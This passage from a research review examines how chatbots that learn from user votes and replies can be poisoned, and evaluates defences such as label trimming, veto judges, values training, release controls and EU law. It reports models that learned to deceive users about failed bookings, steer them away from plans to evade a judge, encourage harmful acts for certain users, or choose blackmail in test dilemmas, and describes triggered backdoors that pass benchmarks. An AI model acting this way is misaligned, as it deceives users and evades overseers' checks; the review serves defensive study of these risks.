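where τ controls how gentle the reduction is. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The top comparison therefore counted for 0.09 of a normal one, the 24,000th for 0.30 and the 48,000th for almost 1. Both versions lose useful information, because an honest label on two very different answers can also teach the model a lot.

The researchers trained on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and swapped 30 per cent of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They swapped labels at random, swapped those with the highest impact, or used one of their own attacks to choose labels that would push the model towards a particular target. They also tried adding an extra pull towards the reference model. The table shows how far each model's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained with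 ordinary DPO on the correct labels, where 0 means no difference:

| Training method | Random swaps | Highest-impact swaps | Targeted swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with extra pull | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with extra pull | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with extra pull | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

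Trim-K did best when the attacker swapped exactly the labels that it deletes. Against the targeted attack, it did slightly worse than no defence. It deleted only 42 per cent of the swapped labels, along with honest comparisons that would have opposed the attack. Combining it with the extra pull lowered the figure to 0.118, but the pull alone lowered it to 0.130, so most of the improvement came from the pull.

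The defences also change the model when every label is correct. If the operator wrongly prepares for 48,000 false labels, Trim-K moves the model 0.018 away from the ordinary one and Soft-Trim-K moves it 0.007. The extra pull alone moves it 0.069. In smaller tests on three datasets with 5 per cent of labels swapped, every version with the extra pull ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO did. These distances don't show how much accuracy the model loses or whether people would like its answers less.

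An older method by Chowdhury and colleagues assumes that errors are random, which is dangerous when they may be deliberate. If 30 per cent of labels are wrong, it multiplies the loss for each recorded label by 1.75 and subtracts 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label, so that random errors cancel out on average. In this experiment, the method cut the deviation under random swaps from 0.041 to 0.010, but under the targeted attack the deviation rose to 1.079, nearly four times that of ordinary DPO.

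It is uncertain how well trimming would work for a chatbot, because the main experiment trained only a weighted sum of fixed features. In a full neural network, a label's impact changes as the model learns, so the initial ranking becomes outdated. The researchers found a similar pattern in a very small network. With 30 per cent of labels swapped, the deviation was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.141 with the extra pull, and 0.115 with both the extra pull and Trim-K. Recalculating the ranking every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106.

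The method also needs pairs of answers instead of votes on single ones, and it guards against swapped labels but not added ones. An attacker who can choose prompts might collect votes on pairs of similar answers. Trimming would not remove these votes, although each would have less effect.

### Learning from what a reply says

A written reply often gives a reason for approval or disapproval, which a vote does not. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues uses the reply to give each token in the model's previous answer a training signal:

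signal = log ( probability of the token given the conversation and the next message ÷ probability given the conversation alone )

A message that gives the model no reason to change its answer should therefore have little effect. In one example, a user asks for an email to a colleague and then types "What is 27*4?", and the signal is close to zero throughout the email. The researchers saw the same with other unrelated messages they examined, although a change of subject sometimes counted as mild approval.

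The researchers also tested how much the method depends on well-chosen conversations. Their main training data came from a curated 3 per cent of WildChat that contained signs of feedback. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a random sample of WildChat instead, its score on a general test of answer quality rose from 49.3 to 50.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for the curated data. Its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4 per cent, while the curated data raised it to 15.5 per cent. Careless and irrelevant replies thus reduced the benefit of training but did not severely damage the model.

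In another experiment, a simulated user wanted short, casual answers for 250 interactions and then wanted the opposite. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. That simulated user was the only one teaching the model, whereas a public service would learn from many people. Honest replies might undo a bad lesson just as quickly there, but hostile users could also undo a good one.

None of the main experiments included hostile or deliberately misleading replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones, and warn that users could reward evasive answers or answers that break the operator's rules.

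The formula suggests that false replies would do the most damage when the model gives them the most weight. Suppose the model correctly writes that a fund "lost" money, with probability 0.6 on that word, and the user replies that the fund made money. If the reply lowers the probability to 0.1, the signal is log(0.1 ÷ 0.6), or about −1.8, and training discourages the correct word. If the model gives the reply little weight and the probability falls only to 0.55, the signal is about −0.09. The method therefore offers some protection when the model has strong evidence against a false claim, but much less on obscure subjects about which it has learned little.

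Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback. These might help when a user asks for something the operator forbids, but they would not show whether the fund made money.

### Safety data and veto models

An operator can also try to counterbalance bad feedback with examples of good behaviour, or use another model to filter out bad examples. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested both on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which they repeatedly trained with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users.

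In one setting, the model acted as a therapist. Some users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when the model encouraged them, while others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users approved of such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background information in the prompt and encouraged them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It did so even when the prompt did not describe these users as gullible.

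The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of user, although nobody planted it deliberately. Honest votes from the other 98 per cent of users did not prevent it, probably because the model learned from them how to treat a different kind of user. The model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, so those tests would not have alerted the operator.

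Williams and colleagues then mixed two public safety datasets into every round of training. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so an operator who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy was working.

For the veto, GPT-4o-mini checked each conversation and removed it from the training data if the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried versions of the veto that used a general instruction, a list of principles, or a score from 1 to 5 with a strict cut-off. They also tried training the chatbot against the rejected answers instead of discarding them. The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

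The veto backfired in a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the error, so without the veto the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. With the veto, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This also avoided the poor ratings that followed an admission of failure, and it was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful.

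In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones the judge had accepted. A veto can therefore create a problem similar to the one an adaptive attacker poses, because as long as users reward a harmful result, training favours whatever version of it the judge misses.

Because the users in these experiments were simulated, the results do not show how often real users would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues also describe the feedback in one of their four settings as unrealistic. The problem does not seem to be limited to one model, since Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

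Related failures appeared later in Kongsilp's agents, which learned from misplaced thanks, and in OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Neither was a new test of the remedies that Williams and colleagues tried, but both support their view that user approval is a risky training target.

### Training on the stated values

The safety datasets in those experiments showed the model which answers people preferred. Training that also explains why an answer is right may carry over better to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* by placing Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could achieve a goal through blackmail, research sabotage, or framing someone for a crime.

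Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

They then got a similar result with a very different dataset, 28 times smaller, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Claude had checked each answer against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewritten the answer to fit. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test.

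In another experiment, training on a large collection of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, so the improvement had to come from something more general. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, which includes many stories about dangerous machines.

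A later assessment from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues succeeded on a limited set of tests and also found that some training helped mainly in situations like its own examples.

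A more important limitation for a chatbot that learns from its users is that Kutasov and colleagues do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Users who vote for flattery or false claims also reward bad behaviour, so a model that starts with good values may still learn that acting against them earns a higher reward.

### Whether the values survive later updates

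To test whether the effects last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared several versions of a smaller Claude model and gave them further training by reward. The versions that had learned from constitution documents kept their advantage. But the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the values they had already learned, so the experiment does not show what would happen if thousands of users rewarded something else.

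Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that a model's trained values can fade even when nobody is trying to change them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked helpful AI systems with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

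The study was small, with a 26-question test, and the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers used to train the other model. The paper also lists survival through ordinary fine-tuning among its contributions, which is hard to reconcile with the loss after 5,000 examples unless it refers to shorter training. Still, the result should concern an operator who trains a model on its values once and then updates it on user data for months, because most of that data will be unrelated to the values and some will contradict them.

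In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations, and found an improvement for all ten. Anthropic says it did not test whether the gains would last through extensive training on other tasks.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on an operator's stated values, updated it repeatedly on feedback from real users, and measured how much of the original training survives. Such an experiment could compare training the values once with repeating that training at every update. It could also test whether explanations protect against bad votes better than the safety data that failed in the therapy setting.

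### What the operator has to know about the attacker

Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K require the operator to set K, an upper limit on the number of false labels, but not to know which labels are false or what the attacker wants. If the attacker swaps more than K labels, the guarantee no longer applies. If K is too high, the operator loses more honest information than necessary. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tests wrong values of K by swapping 20 per cent of the labels and setting K from 0 to 32 per cent of the data. With the extra pull, both methods stayed closer to the clean model than ordinary DPO at every setting. This was mostly due to the pull, which on one dataset cut the deviation from 0.074 to 0.039 without any trimming. The method by Chowdhury and colleagues requires more, because the operator must know the error rate and the errors must be random.

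When a chatbot learns from replies, the operator does not need to estimate how many users are hostile, but relies on the model to give false corrections little weight. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a subject the model knows poorly.

To use safety data or a veto, the operator needs to anticipate the harmful behaviour but not who will encourage it. Both methods can therefore address honest users who reward flattery as well as trolls, whereas a limit on false labels does nothing about sincere labels that reward bad behaviour. Anticipating every form of a behaviour is hard, however. In the booking experiment, a judge looking for harm accepted a chatbot that steered people away from their plans.

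Training on stated values requires the operator to know the least about the attacker, because the operator only has to explain its own values. But it is unlikely to stop someone from planting a false claim about an obscure company. A model trained to value honesty can still repeat the claim if it has no other evidence that the claim is false.

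## Institutional safeguards: release checks, rollback, responsibility and law

Besides choosing how to train the chatbot, an operator decides whose feedback to accept, how long to wait before using it, who can stop a release and how to undo a bad one. The evidence on these safeguards comes mostly from company statements, privacy policies, official guidance and laws. These record what organisations promise or must do, but seldom whether the safeguards work.

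### Who may teach the chatbot

An update starts with data collection, so the first safeguard is to decide who may contribute. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Four also appeared to include children's chats, so some of the people whose chats train these models may be too young to judge the answers. The policies often left out essential information.

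Policies also change. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic did not train on customers' data by default, with exceptions such as conversations that a user had rated. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* later introduced a choice about training for individual users, and a five-year storage period for those who agree. The table compares its terms with OpenAI's:

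| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users' chats | Trains on them unless the user opts out | Trains on them if the user allows it |
| Changing one's mind | Opting out protects new conversations | Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training |
| Rated conversations | May train on them even if the user has opted out | May train on them, and stores them for up to five years |
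| Business customers' data | Trains on it only if the organisation opts in | Trains on it if the customer gives feedback or otherwise agrees |

For both companies, pressing a feedback button counts as permission to use the conversation. An attacker can therefore refuse ordinary training and still vote.

Consent rules protect privacy, but they do little against poisoning because attackers will consent. The rules can even raise the share of training data that comes from attackers. Suppose 10,000 honest users and 100 attackers each contribute one conversation. If half the honest users opt out and none of the attackers do, the attackers' share rises from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

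Another safeguard is to limit how much each person can contribute, which requires the operator to know which votes came from the same account. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and its *Is my data used for training* describes the same step for business customers. This protects users' privacy, but it could also prevent the company from judging votes by a user's record. An operator can avoid this conflict by applying the limit before it removes the ID, or by replacing each ID with a random code that stays the same across one person's votes.

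An operator can use some hostile conversations to improve its detection of attacks without teaching the chatbot what the attacker wanted it to learn. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, the company may use chats flagged for safety review to train models that help enforce its usage policy, even if the user has not agreed to training.

### Records, delay and human review

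Once feedback arrives, the operator can record where each item came from. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend a database that people can add to but not secretly edit, where whoever makes a change signs it cryptographically. They also recommend signatures for the data used for training on human feedback.

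Signatures would help expose an insider who swapped labels in a finished dataset, the kind of attacker assumed in much of the theory. Like source records for stored notes, they would not show that an ordinary user's contribution is false, but they become useful once somebody discovers the attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes "poison forensics", which traces an attack back to the training examples that caused it. If the source of those examples was recorded, the operator can then find everything else the attacker sent.

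Delay gives an operator time to notice an attack before it affects the model. The NSA and its partners discuss a similar problem at Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its text at known times twice a month. An attacker can insert a false statement just before a copy is made, so that the copy includes it before anyone corrects it. One analysis found that attackers could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest copying the pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

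A chatbot's operator could also hold votes for several weeks before training on them and keep the training date secret. Unlike Wikipedia edits, which anyone can see, votes are visible only to the operator, so waiting helps only if the operator uses the time to look for suspicious patterns.

Reviewers are unlikely to find a small attack by sampling at random. If 100 of ten million votes are hostile and reviewers check 10,000, they have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing even one hostile vote. Checking subjects where votes have suddenly multiplied would work better. An obscure company that normally gets 20 votes and now has 120 would stand out, unless the attacker spread the extra 100 over many months.

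### Who can stop a release

The checks OpenAI ran before the sycophantic GPT-4o update did not all have the same influence on its release. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do with the model. Tests for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception were used more to track progress, and the testers who felt that something was off could only advise.

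In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence against the model was indirect or came from people's judgment. It also promised to give testers' hands-on checks more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase. It said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said it was changing how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

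These announcements can't show whether the company kept its promises. Anyone can check whether the release notes list limitations, but outsiders usually can't see whether a tester's objection stopped a launch or managers overruled it. OpenAI could make this easier to check by publishing how many candidate models it rejected and why.

The new blocking rule addresses what went wrong in April 2025, when the company released the model despite a warning. It would help less against a narrow attack, because testers can only object to what they notice. Flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, but a planted falsehood might appear in answer to only one question in 100,000. A test with 10,000 randomly chosen questions would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one that triggers it. An alpha phase has the same weakness, and a hostile user could volunteer for it.

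NIST similarly notes that standard performance measures usually reveal poisoning that damages a whole model, but that targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against". It also cites a proof that some defences are impossible when an attacker targets a particular group of similar cases.

### Who can change the stated values

Testers who compare a model with the operator's stated values need those values to stay fixed while users influence the model's behaviour. OpenAI says it starts from the principles in its Model Spec and uses votes to teach its models how to apply them. On this account, votes can change how a model behaves but not the Model Spec itself.

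This separation can offer little protection, as the GPT-4o case shows. The Model Spec still discouraged sycophancy while users' votes probably helped train a sycophantic model. Whoever sets the weight of those votes in training therefore has some of the same power as whoever edits the values. An operator could require the same approval for both decisions and keep a signed record of who made them, as the NSA and its partners recommend for changes to training data.

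OpenAI also said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. People giving this feedback would know they were helping to set a rule for everyone, which they may not realise when they rate an answer. But organised groups would have a stronger reason to vote in large numbers, so the process would need protection against false accounts.

Personalisation is a safer way to satisfy differing tastes. OpenAI planned to let users choose among several default personalities, so that one person could have a warmer chatbot without making it warmer for everyone else. These choices would be safe for other users only if the company did not also use them to train the shared model.

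### Rollout, monitoring and rollback

An operator can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it gradually. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so a release to 1 per cent would have reached about 5 million while the company watched for problems. OpenAI would also have had to read what those users wrote, because its earlier trial on a small group had produced favourable numbers.

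Monitoring can reveal that a model has changed, but the reason may be unclear. NSA and its partners suggest that a slow change is more likely to be "data drift", in which a system's inputs come to differ from its training data, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This rule is unreliable for a chatbot that learns from its users. GPT-4o changed abruptly without any reported attacker, and an adaptive attacker can spread false votes over months. The agencies' remedy for data drift includes regular retraining on recent data, but a poisoning attack also depends on that retraining.

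A rollback restores the old weights but doesn't remove the user votes that caused the problem. If the operator trains the next version on those votes with the same settings, the problem may return, so the operator should set them aside until it understands what happened. It must also check persistent memory, because restoring the weights doesn't delete false notes stored there.

Removing the effect of particular data from a model is harder. The most dependable way is to return to a version from before the bad data arrived and retrain it without that data. The operator must have kept the old version and a record of the training data, and must repeat any useful training done since then. NIST lists quicker repairs for backdoors, such as removing parts of the network or training it further, but most of the backdoor defences it reviews were designed for image classifiers. Anthropic's promise about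 deleted conversations covers only future training, so a model that has already learned from one may keep what it learned.

### Which step would have stopped the known failures

Tay needed better testing before release. A tester who tried the "repeat after me" command with an offensive sentence could have found the weakness that produced many of the worst tweets. Holding new data back from training could have blocked whatever Tay did learn from trolls, but not the tweets they dictated. The public record doesn't justify NIST's confidence in describing Tay as the first real-world poisoning attack.

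The safeguard missing for GPT-4o was a person with the authority to delay the release over a vague objection. Limiting each user's votes would have done little in that case or in Composer's, where monitoring detected the needless questions.

NIST also describes attacks on two learning systems that were not chatbots. Around the time of Tay's release, attackers sent millions of emails to try to train Gmail's spam filter to let their later messages through. Other attackers submitted slightly different samples of one family of ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money, so that the service VirusTotal would misclassify it. These attacks are clearer evidence than Tay that people will poison a system that learns from the public when they can profit. Limiting submissions from each sender and searching for near-duplicates could have made both attacks harder.

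The coin-flip attack would be harder to stop because the usual release tests would probably miss it. Limits on each account would make the attack more difficult to carry out, and records of each vote's source would help with the clean-up.

### Slow and fast updates

An operator can keep a model frozen between infrequent, carefully checked updates. Reviewers then have weeks to inspect the data, testers can study one candidate closely, and hostile feedback cannot affect the weights in the meantime.

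Composer's five-hour cycle leaves time for automated tests but very little for human review. Staff could not read billions of tokens or talk to each version at length in that time. The operator could still train every five hours on feedback that is several weeks old, but it would lose the up-to-date feedback that Jackson and colleagues value in the short cycle.

With a fast cycle, an operator also releases more faulty versions before anyone notices a problem. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to conclude that GPT-4o was misbehaving. On a five-hour cycle, an operator would have released nine more versions by then, each trained partly on users' reactions to the faulty version before it.

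Small losses can add up if the operator compares each version only with the one before. Suppose its tests overlook a drop in quality of 0.2 per cent. After 30 days at this pace, or 144 updates, quality could have fallen by a quarter:

0.998^144 ≈ 0.75

Comparing every version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline, provided that the tests measured the right kind of quality.

Fast updates also have advantages. An operator that makes smaller changes can trace a problem to its cause more easily than OpenAI could after its combined April update. It can also learn of problems sooner, as with Composer, which usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. With five updates a year, by contrast, a fault that nobody rolls back lasts about ten weeks, and an attacker has just as long to collect votes for the next update.

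An operator can repair a model quickly without letting it learn quickly, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o without retraining. An operator that lets its model learn slowly but has rehearsed rollback well therefore keeps much of the benefit of fast updates. Fast learning is easier to justify when mistakes soon become obvious, as when code fails to run. It is riskier for factual claims, personal advice and code with hidden security flaws, because users may keep approving bad answers.

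### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The advice from NIST and from the NSA and its partners is voluntary. The NSA and its partners wrote mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators. They advise protecting user feedback as carefully as any other training data, and testing a system again each time new data or feedback enters the model. At Composer's fastest pace, this would mean nearly five rounds of testing a day.

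They also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a few poisoned examples. The experiments described earlier support this mainly when the clean data concern the attacker's subject. NIST is more cautious about defences in general, warning that developers adopt many of them because they appear to work, without proof, and that new attacks may defeat them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes some safeguards compulsory. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. For example, a recruitment tool might favour one kind of applicant and then learn from the hiring decisions it influenced. The article also requires systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their behaviour, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

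*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as something that can change a system without an attacker. The Act also deals with them separately from data poisoning, although in a chatbot the same votes can contribute to both. A company might argue that dishonest customers are not "unauthorised third parties" under the Act, because they have permission to press the feedback button. The Act's explicit reference to data poisoning suggests that the rule should still apply to them.

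Article 15 of the Act covers only high-risk systems. These include certain products and safety components under EU product law (Annex I) and systems for specific sensitive uses, such as biometric identification (Annex III). A chatbot for general conversation is not high-risk just because it learns from its users.

The article also does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers did this partly because technical standards and national oversight were behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the bodies writing the standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management. A company that follows such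 a standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement, so until the rest are ready, companies are less certain what the law requires.

Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that this monitoring should help providers deal promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn.

High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates generally fall under the rules only if their designs later change significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. For other systems that learn from their users, whether the rules apply may depend on what counts as a design change, because thousands of small updates can greatly alter a system's behaviour without anyone redesigning it.

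## How well the protections have been tested

A law can require measures against poisoning, but an operator still has to find out whether they work. Most published tests check whether an attack succeeds after one round of training, but few check how much a defence harms honest users or whether it still works months later.

### What a sound test has to measure

A test should measure how often ordinary users get bad answers to normal questions, and how many accounts, how many votes and how much time an attack requires. A defence that raises the number of votes needed from 100 to 1,000 has some value, even though a determined attacker can still succeed.

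A test should also measure how much honest feedback a defence discards and how useful the chatbot remains. It should repeat all these measurements over many updates, because small errors can accumulate and attackers can return.

Fendley and colleagues list six measures that researchers use to describe poisoning attacks, including success rate, efficiency and persistence. None of the six measures how much honest data a defence removes or how many accounts an attacker needs. Of the 65 papers in their review, 35 examine whether an attack survives defences, but only 23 examine whether it survives further fine-tuning, which a chatbot undergoes as it learns from its users.

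### PoisonBench and its successors

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, introduced a standard test for poisoned preference data and ran it on 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, they poisoned 3 per cent of a public dataset so that a model would mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" They scored the result in two ways:

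attack success = share of answers with the name when the trigger is present − share from a clean model

stealth = 1 − | share of answers with the name when the trigger is absent − share from a clean model |

If a clean model mentions Tesla in 1 per cent of its answers, and a poisoned one mentions it in 60 per cent with the trigger and 2 per cent without it, attack success is 59 percentage points and stealth is 0.99. Across the 22 models, attack success averaged over four names ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points. Larger models were not consistently safer. Stealth was above 0.97 for 21 of the models.

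The results depended heavily on details of the attack. With "What do you think?" as the trigger, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model mentioned Tesla only 5.6 points more often than a clean model. With "energy saving mode" as the trigger, the difference was 93.6 points. A tester who tried only the ordinary question would have wrongly concluded that the model was resistant.

Models also responded to triggers they had never seen. The team attached the years 2024 and 2025 to poisoned examples and the years 2022 and 2023 to clean ones. Llama 3's helpfulness score was about 63 when the prompt gave a year from 2020 to 2023, and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It stayed low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year was in the training data. Tests run in one year could therefore miss a backdoor that becomes active the next.

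Fu and colleagues compared training methods on one 7-billion-parameter model, using an attack that made its answers worse when a trigger was present. The method by Chowdhury and colleagues, which corrects for random label errors, barely helped, with an average attack success of 28.6 compared with 30.0 for DPO. IPO lowered it to 22.7 but also changed the model's behaviour more when the trigger was absent, a side effect that attack success doesn't measure.

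PoisonBench has two main limitations as a test for public chatbots. Its attacker can rewrite the answers in the training data, which an ordinary voter cannot do, and it covers only one round of training.

In the *PoisonForge* benchmark, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) mixed 10 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones to make models insert a chosen year, animal, place or name when they wrote poems or stories. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each of 12 models. The average success rate was 38.8 per cent, but with the most effective version it exceeded 70 per cent on 11 models. An operator needs both figures, because an attacker can choose the version that works best.

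Sun and colleagues also measured spillover, the share of answers to unrelated requests that contained the planted word. It averaged 0.47 per cent, so a tester would seldom see the word without asking for a poem or a story. In PoisonForge, as in PoisonBench, the attacker writes the training examples, so the results provide little evidence about attacks made through votes.

*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether everyday conversations with a user corrupt what a personal assistant stores in its persistent memory. Each conversation has 24 exchanges and comes with four matched versions containing a single planted instruction, so testers can separate accidental damage from a deliberate attack.

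### Tests that a poisoned model can pass

Poisoning a model hardly changes its scores on general benchmarks. Even when Hillel and colleagues gave their attacker direct access to the training data, the model's score on a short general test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. Across PoisonForge's 12 models, scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point.

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, which adapts PoisonBench's training procedure, models trained on poisoned preferences still improved on the benchmark for the task. An operator who chose training data by its effect on that score could therefore have accepted the poisoned data. A steady score on a general benchmark does not show that a model is free of poisoning, but general benchmarks are still useful for checking whether a defence has damaged the model's abilities.

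Results also depend on how the question is asked. The animal that Hillel and colleagues invented had a clear effect only when the model had to choose between set answers, so a defence that improved only those results might make little difference to users.

*TPO* (2026) describes a test of one defence. The researchers swapped between 10 and 40 per cent of the labels in a dataset and measured how often the trained model ranked the better of two answers higher. This test is limited because a model that ranks answers correctly may not write good ones. Answer length can also affect the result. In PoisonForge, attack success fell from 34 per cent for texts of 100 words to 12 per cent for texts of 1,000. Tests should therefore use the kinds of questions that users ask and let the model answer at its usual length.

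### Errors in automatic scoring

Researchers usually have a program score the chatbot's answers because there are too many to read, but these programs can miss toxic text. The toxicity classifier that Weeks and colleagues tuned to avoid false alarms found only 66 per cent of it.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for such errors if testers know the scorer's sensitivity (the share of bad answers it catches) and specificity (the share of good answers it passes). The standard correction is

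true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the scorer's sensitivity is 0.66 and its specificity is 0.99. If it flags 22 per cent of a chatbot's replies, the true rate is 0.21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 per cent. If it flags 1 per cent, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms could account for all the flags. Such a scorer can therefore measure an attack only if it affects many replies.

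The correction can mislead testers who are comparing two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can even reverse the models' ranking if the scorer makes different errors on each. For example, suppose an undefended chatbot gives crude insults in 20 per cent of its replies, and the scorer catches 66 per cent of them. A defended chatbot gives subtle insults in 30 per cent of its replies, and the scorer catches 30 per cent of them. If the scorer raises no false alarms, the measured rates are 13 and 9 per cent. Correcting both for a 66 per cent catch rate gives 20 and 14 per cent, so the defence appears to reduce insults when it has increased them.

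A filter removes the harmful examples it recognises and leaves those it misses. If testers then score the chatbot with the same filter, they will overlook what it learned from the remaining examples. They need to check samples of the output by hand, separately for each model.

Hillel and colleagues checked their scorer, GPT-4o, by hand. They reviewed 80 per cent of its verdicts in preliminary experiments, used the mistakes to improve its instructions, and eventually agreed with all the verdicts they reviewed. In each larger experiment, they checked 20 more answers. Twenty correct verdicts out of 20 are reassuring, but at 95 per cent confidence the error rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

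### Attackers who follow a script

Simulated trolls, such as those in SafetyMix by Ju and colleagues, usually follow fixed rules whatever the filter does. Real attackers can change their approach when an attack fails, like the attacker in Weeks and colleagues' experiments who reworded insults to get past the classifier. Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

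Testing several kinds of attack also helps avoid wrong conclusions about what causes the harm. Feng and colleagues ran hostile conversations on two copies of a model, one that updated its weights during the conversation and one that stayed frozen. Without the frozen copy, they would have blamed learning for harm that the conversations caused anyway. With their main attack, updating raised the attacker's success rate within ten tries by 16 to 31 percentage points. With an attack whose messages looked harmless until the final request, the change ranged from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 4. With a third attack, the change never exceeded 2.5 points.

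Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters more strictly in *Phantom Transfer*. They planted a hidden preference, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, in ordinary-looking training text and gave some of the defences full details of the attack. None of the 11 defences reliably removed the preference. The team also deleted 10 per cent of the data at random for comparison, and confirmed that their strongest filters could stop other attacks. Without these controls, a reader could not tell whether a filter failed because the attack was strong or because the filter was badly built.

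An ordinary voter could not easily copy this attack because it requires control of the text, and in most of the experiments the attack text made up the whole training set. The attack's strength also depended on the share of poisoned data. It worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, both of which are 40%. The finding that a fixed number of examples is enough therefore does not hold for every kind of poisoning, and a good test should vary the number and the share separately.

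### Why a detection rate is not enough

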